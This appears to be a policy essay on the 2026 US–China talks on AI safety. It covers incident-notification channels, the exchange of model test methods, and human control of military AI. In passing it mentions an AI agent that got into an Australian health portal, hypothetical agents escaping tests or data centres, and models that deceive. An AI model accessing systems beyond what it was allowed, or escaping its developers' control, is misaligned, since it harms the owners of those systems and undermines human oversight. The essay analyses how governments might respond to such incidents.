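| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Interest in cooperating on AI safety | US: humans must be involved in military decisions | Nothing known |

The Geneva meeting was the two countries' first government dialogue on AI, and it ended without a joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says many observers took this as a sign that the dialogue could extend to military strategy. But Donald Trump then returned to office, and the second round of talks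 never took place. In 2025 neither country supported the UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, despite their statement in Lima.

Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to start a government dialogue, while Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to stop "non-state actors" from getting hold of advanced models. According to Fudan University, he also said the United States would build American values into AI and "roll those out to the world", which China is unlikely to have agreed to.

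On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic policy, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

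Xi visited Washington later that week, and each government published its own list of results. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same words, and neither version defines an incident. Officials probably negotiated the wording together, which makes it the closest thing to a joint text on AI from the 2026 meetings.

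The two lists also differ on what to call the technology. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI". Asked about the term, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious when only Washington reports that Xi has agreed to something.

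That caution applies to the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions in a television interview the next day, and VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted remark doesn't mention the military, though Xi may well have agreed to more in private.

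*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said the leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not say what these would be. In Shenzhen he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he is willing to make rules with Xi but not through an international body.

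Both September lists included a promise of another exchange on AI by the end of November. The Korea Times said this would probably be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. There is no reliable sign that officials held a separate session by early December, so the new dialogue may not yet have included an extended technical discussion.

### Notifying each other of incidents

The two governments would have to specify which incidents must be reported, and how soon, before a failure to report could count as a breach. Bessent's phrase about threats to national security can be interpreted in many ways. If the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian portal for health statistics had entered a Chinese one instead, Beijing would probably have expected a warning, but Washington could have replied that health statistics have little to do with national security.

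A lower threshold would settle some of these arguments but produce more notices. Suppose American developers have 200 incidents a year, two of which could look to China like deliberate attacks. If the rule covered 40 incidents, including those two, only one notice in 20 would matter, and Chinese officials might stop reading them carefully. A rule that covered just five incidents would be easier to manage but might miss one of the two. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has published a count of such incidents.)

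The victim of a break-in may not know whose AI model was used, and open models make this harder to determine. If criminals download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, the developer and the Chinese government may never find out. Most leading American models run on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can often check its records. A duty to report incidents involving a country's own models would therefore produce more American notices than Chinese ones, even if both governments were honest. Bessent has already claimed that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, so Washington could easily mistake Beijing's ignorance for bad faith. A duty limited to incidents the developer knows about, such as a model escaping from the developer's own tests, would be fairer and easier to apply.

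A warning can prevent retaliation for an accident only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments have not said who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. They could start by agreeing to answer regular test calls. The caller would know immediately if the other side failed to answer, and neither side would have to reveal anything about its models.

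The governments also need to hear from their companies in time to act. Analysts told The Straits Times that the lack of private-sector involvement was a weakness of the proposed system. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be far too long if an agent were still moving through a Chinese network, and companies send those reports to the state rather than the federal government.

### Exchanging test methods

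In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the two sides to work in Shenzhen on sharing their testing methods, but neither government has reported a result.

A general promise to exchange methods would be almost impossible to break, because a government could hand over an old list of questions and claim to have complied. A stricter promise might require each side to supply, by a fixed date, a working test of whether a model will help someone break into a bank's network, with instructions for scoring the answers. The recipient could run the test to see whether it worked, but would not know whether the sender had kept a better one.

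This exchange is useful to the United States even though its testers can download open Chinese models, because by then anyone else can download them too. Dangerous capabilities have to be found before release, when usually only the Chinese developer has the model. Washington therefore has an interest in that developer having a good test, even if American officials never see the results. Beijing has a similar interest in American models, whose weights Chinese testers cannot get.

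One objection to sharing test methods is that American officials would be giving them to companies they accuse of theft. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output. China called the charge "groundless". The dispute makes Washington unlikely to share methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. Tests of whether a model refuses a harmful request would be safer to share first.

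### Keeping humans in control of major military action

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways during one interview. He said that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

These are different rules. Suppose an officer sends 500 drones into an area and their software chooses the targets. The first version would probably require a person to help choose each target. The third would require only that the officer give the order. What the second would require depends on what "major" and "autonomous" mean. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

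A rival would find a breach very hard to detect, because a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that does not. Human involvement can also become a formality, as when an officer has to approve 600 targets in an hour and has six seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

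Trump and Xi both have reason to keep control, since neither would want software to start a war that he had not chosen. But AI's speed makes it tempting to give up that control. Liao says China's armed forces have looked to AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. On 30 September, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A new command does not breach the understanding, but a Chinese general who expects American drones to act without waiting for approval has a reason to let his own do the same.

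The nuclear version agreed in Lima seems much more likely to last. A mistaken launch could destroy both countries. Each has nuclear forces that could probably survive a first strike, so neither gains much by letting a machine make the launch decision a few minutes faster.

The main source for a military understanding is a treasury secretary, which is also odd. The two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum would be a more natural place to define a major military action, but neither government has said it will cover AI.

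### Useful habits or empty gestures

Supporters of the talks argue that officials have to get used to dealing with each other before they can agree on anything difficult. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the New York meeting was a success because both sides had committed to continue, and that substance would follow "only after mutual trust is built". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the Washington summit but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

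A sceptic would point out that neither side has given anything up, and that the latest US chip controls took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The agreements so far are shallow by the standard Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, since neither country has visibly changed how it develops or uses AI.

The sceptic is right that a warning channel demands little of either government, but it can still prevent misunderstandings while they compete. A stronger objection is that the talks may not lead to a wider standard. The Geneva dialogue lapsed after one meeting when the American administration changed, so any habits it built did not outlast the officials involved. VOA reports that communication on AI incidents still relies largely on direct contact between senior officials. That contact could also lapse when those officials leave.

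The 1988 missile agreement partly supports both sides of the argument. In 2023 Russia suspended its last treaty with the United States limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. A narrow duty can therefore survive the collapse of wider cooperation, but this one did not prevent that collapse.

The United States and China also disagree about where their talks should lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and said the UN should have a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration has rejected international control of AI. If the talks produce a useful testing method, China may want to take it to the UN, while the United States may want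 to keep it bilateral or promote it as an American standard.

The first real evidence of cooperation would be a government doing something it would rather avoid. For example, the United States might tell China about an embarrassing AI escape before journalists learned of it, or China might order its developers to report incidents within hours so it could warn the United States. Another round of talks would be much weaker evidence.

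### What other countries could add

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not directly protect other countries. Australia had no part in testing the agent that got into its health portal. An incident may also start in a third country. For example, a Chinese company's agent could escape from a rented data centre in Malaysia that uses American chips. It is unclear which government would then have to send the warning, or whether Malaysia would receive one.

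In September 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of frontier AI models. More than 20 countries backed it, as did Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Demand for limits therefore extends beyond the United States and China, but the call gives its backers no direct control over American or Chinese laboratories.

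Singapore's proposals are more specific than the US–China talks, which have not publicly addressed what a developer should do after a bad test result. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on ties between Singapore and China that countries could regulate AI differently but should agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, when a result should trigger extra safeguards, and how to share information about serious failures. The safeguards could include limits on which tools a model can access and a way for operators to intervene.

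Singapore is also well placed to help with the exchange of tests. It has close ties with both countries and belongs to the international network of AI testing bodies, which China has not joined. It could run an American test and a Chinese test on the same open model and publish the differences in method. Neither country would have to admit the other's inspectors. But Singapore takes part in Pax Silica and needs American licences for advanced chips, so Beijing might not see it as neutral.

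Experts disagree on which danger matters most. Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, told the same forum that misuse by "bad people" was probably a greater risk today than AI escaping control. Zhang Hongjiang of Tsinghua University in Beijing worried more about models that deceive and evolve. Bessent's emphasis on terrorists and criminals is closer to He Ruimin's view, which is also easier for rivals to share because neither has to describe the other as the threat.

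### Could the OECD take part?

No known proposal would give the OECD a role in the US–China channel. The OECD would be a poor choice to run the channel because a warning might contain secrets about a country's networks, and China would be sending them to an organisation in which the United States has a vote and China does not.

The OECD could more plausibly contribute its format for reporting AI incidents. The United States and China could copy the parts they need without China adhering to any OECD standard, much as the G20 borrowed from the OECD's AI Principles in 2019. If other countries used the same format, Japan or Singapore could warn either government in a form its officials already knew how to read. An urgent notice would also need details such as technical traces of the AI agent involved and the name of someone who could shut it down.

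The OECD could also help after an emergency. Some months later, Washington and Beijing could release summaries of their notices with the secrets removed, and the OECD could add these to its public incident monitor. An OECD committee could invite Chinese officials to discuss how to define an incident. Both steps would let other countries learn from accidents that the two governments might otherwise keep secret, though either government could still release nothing.
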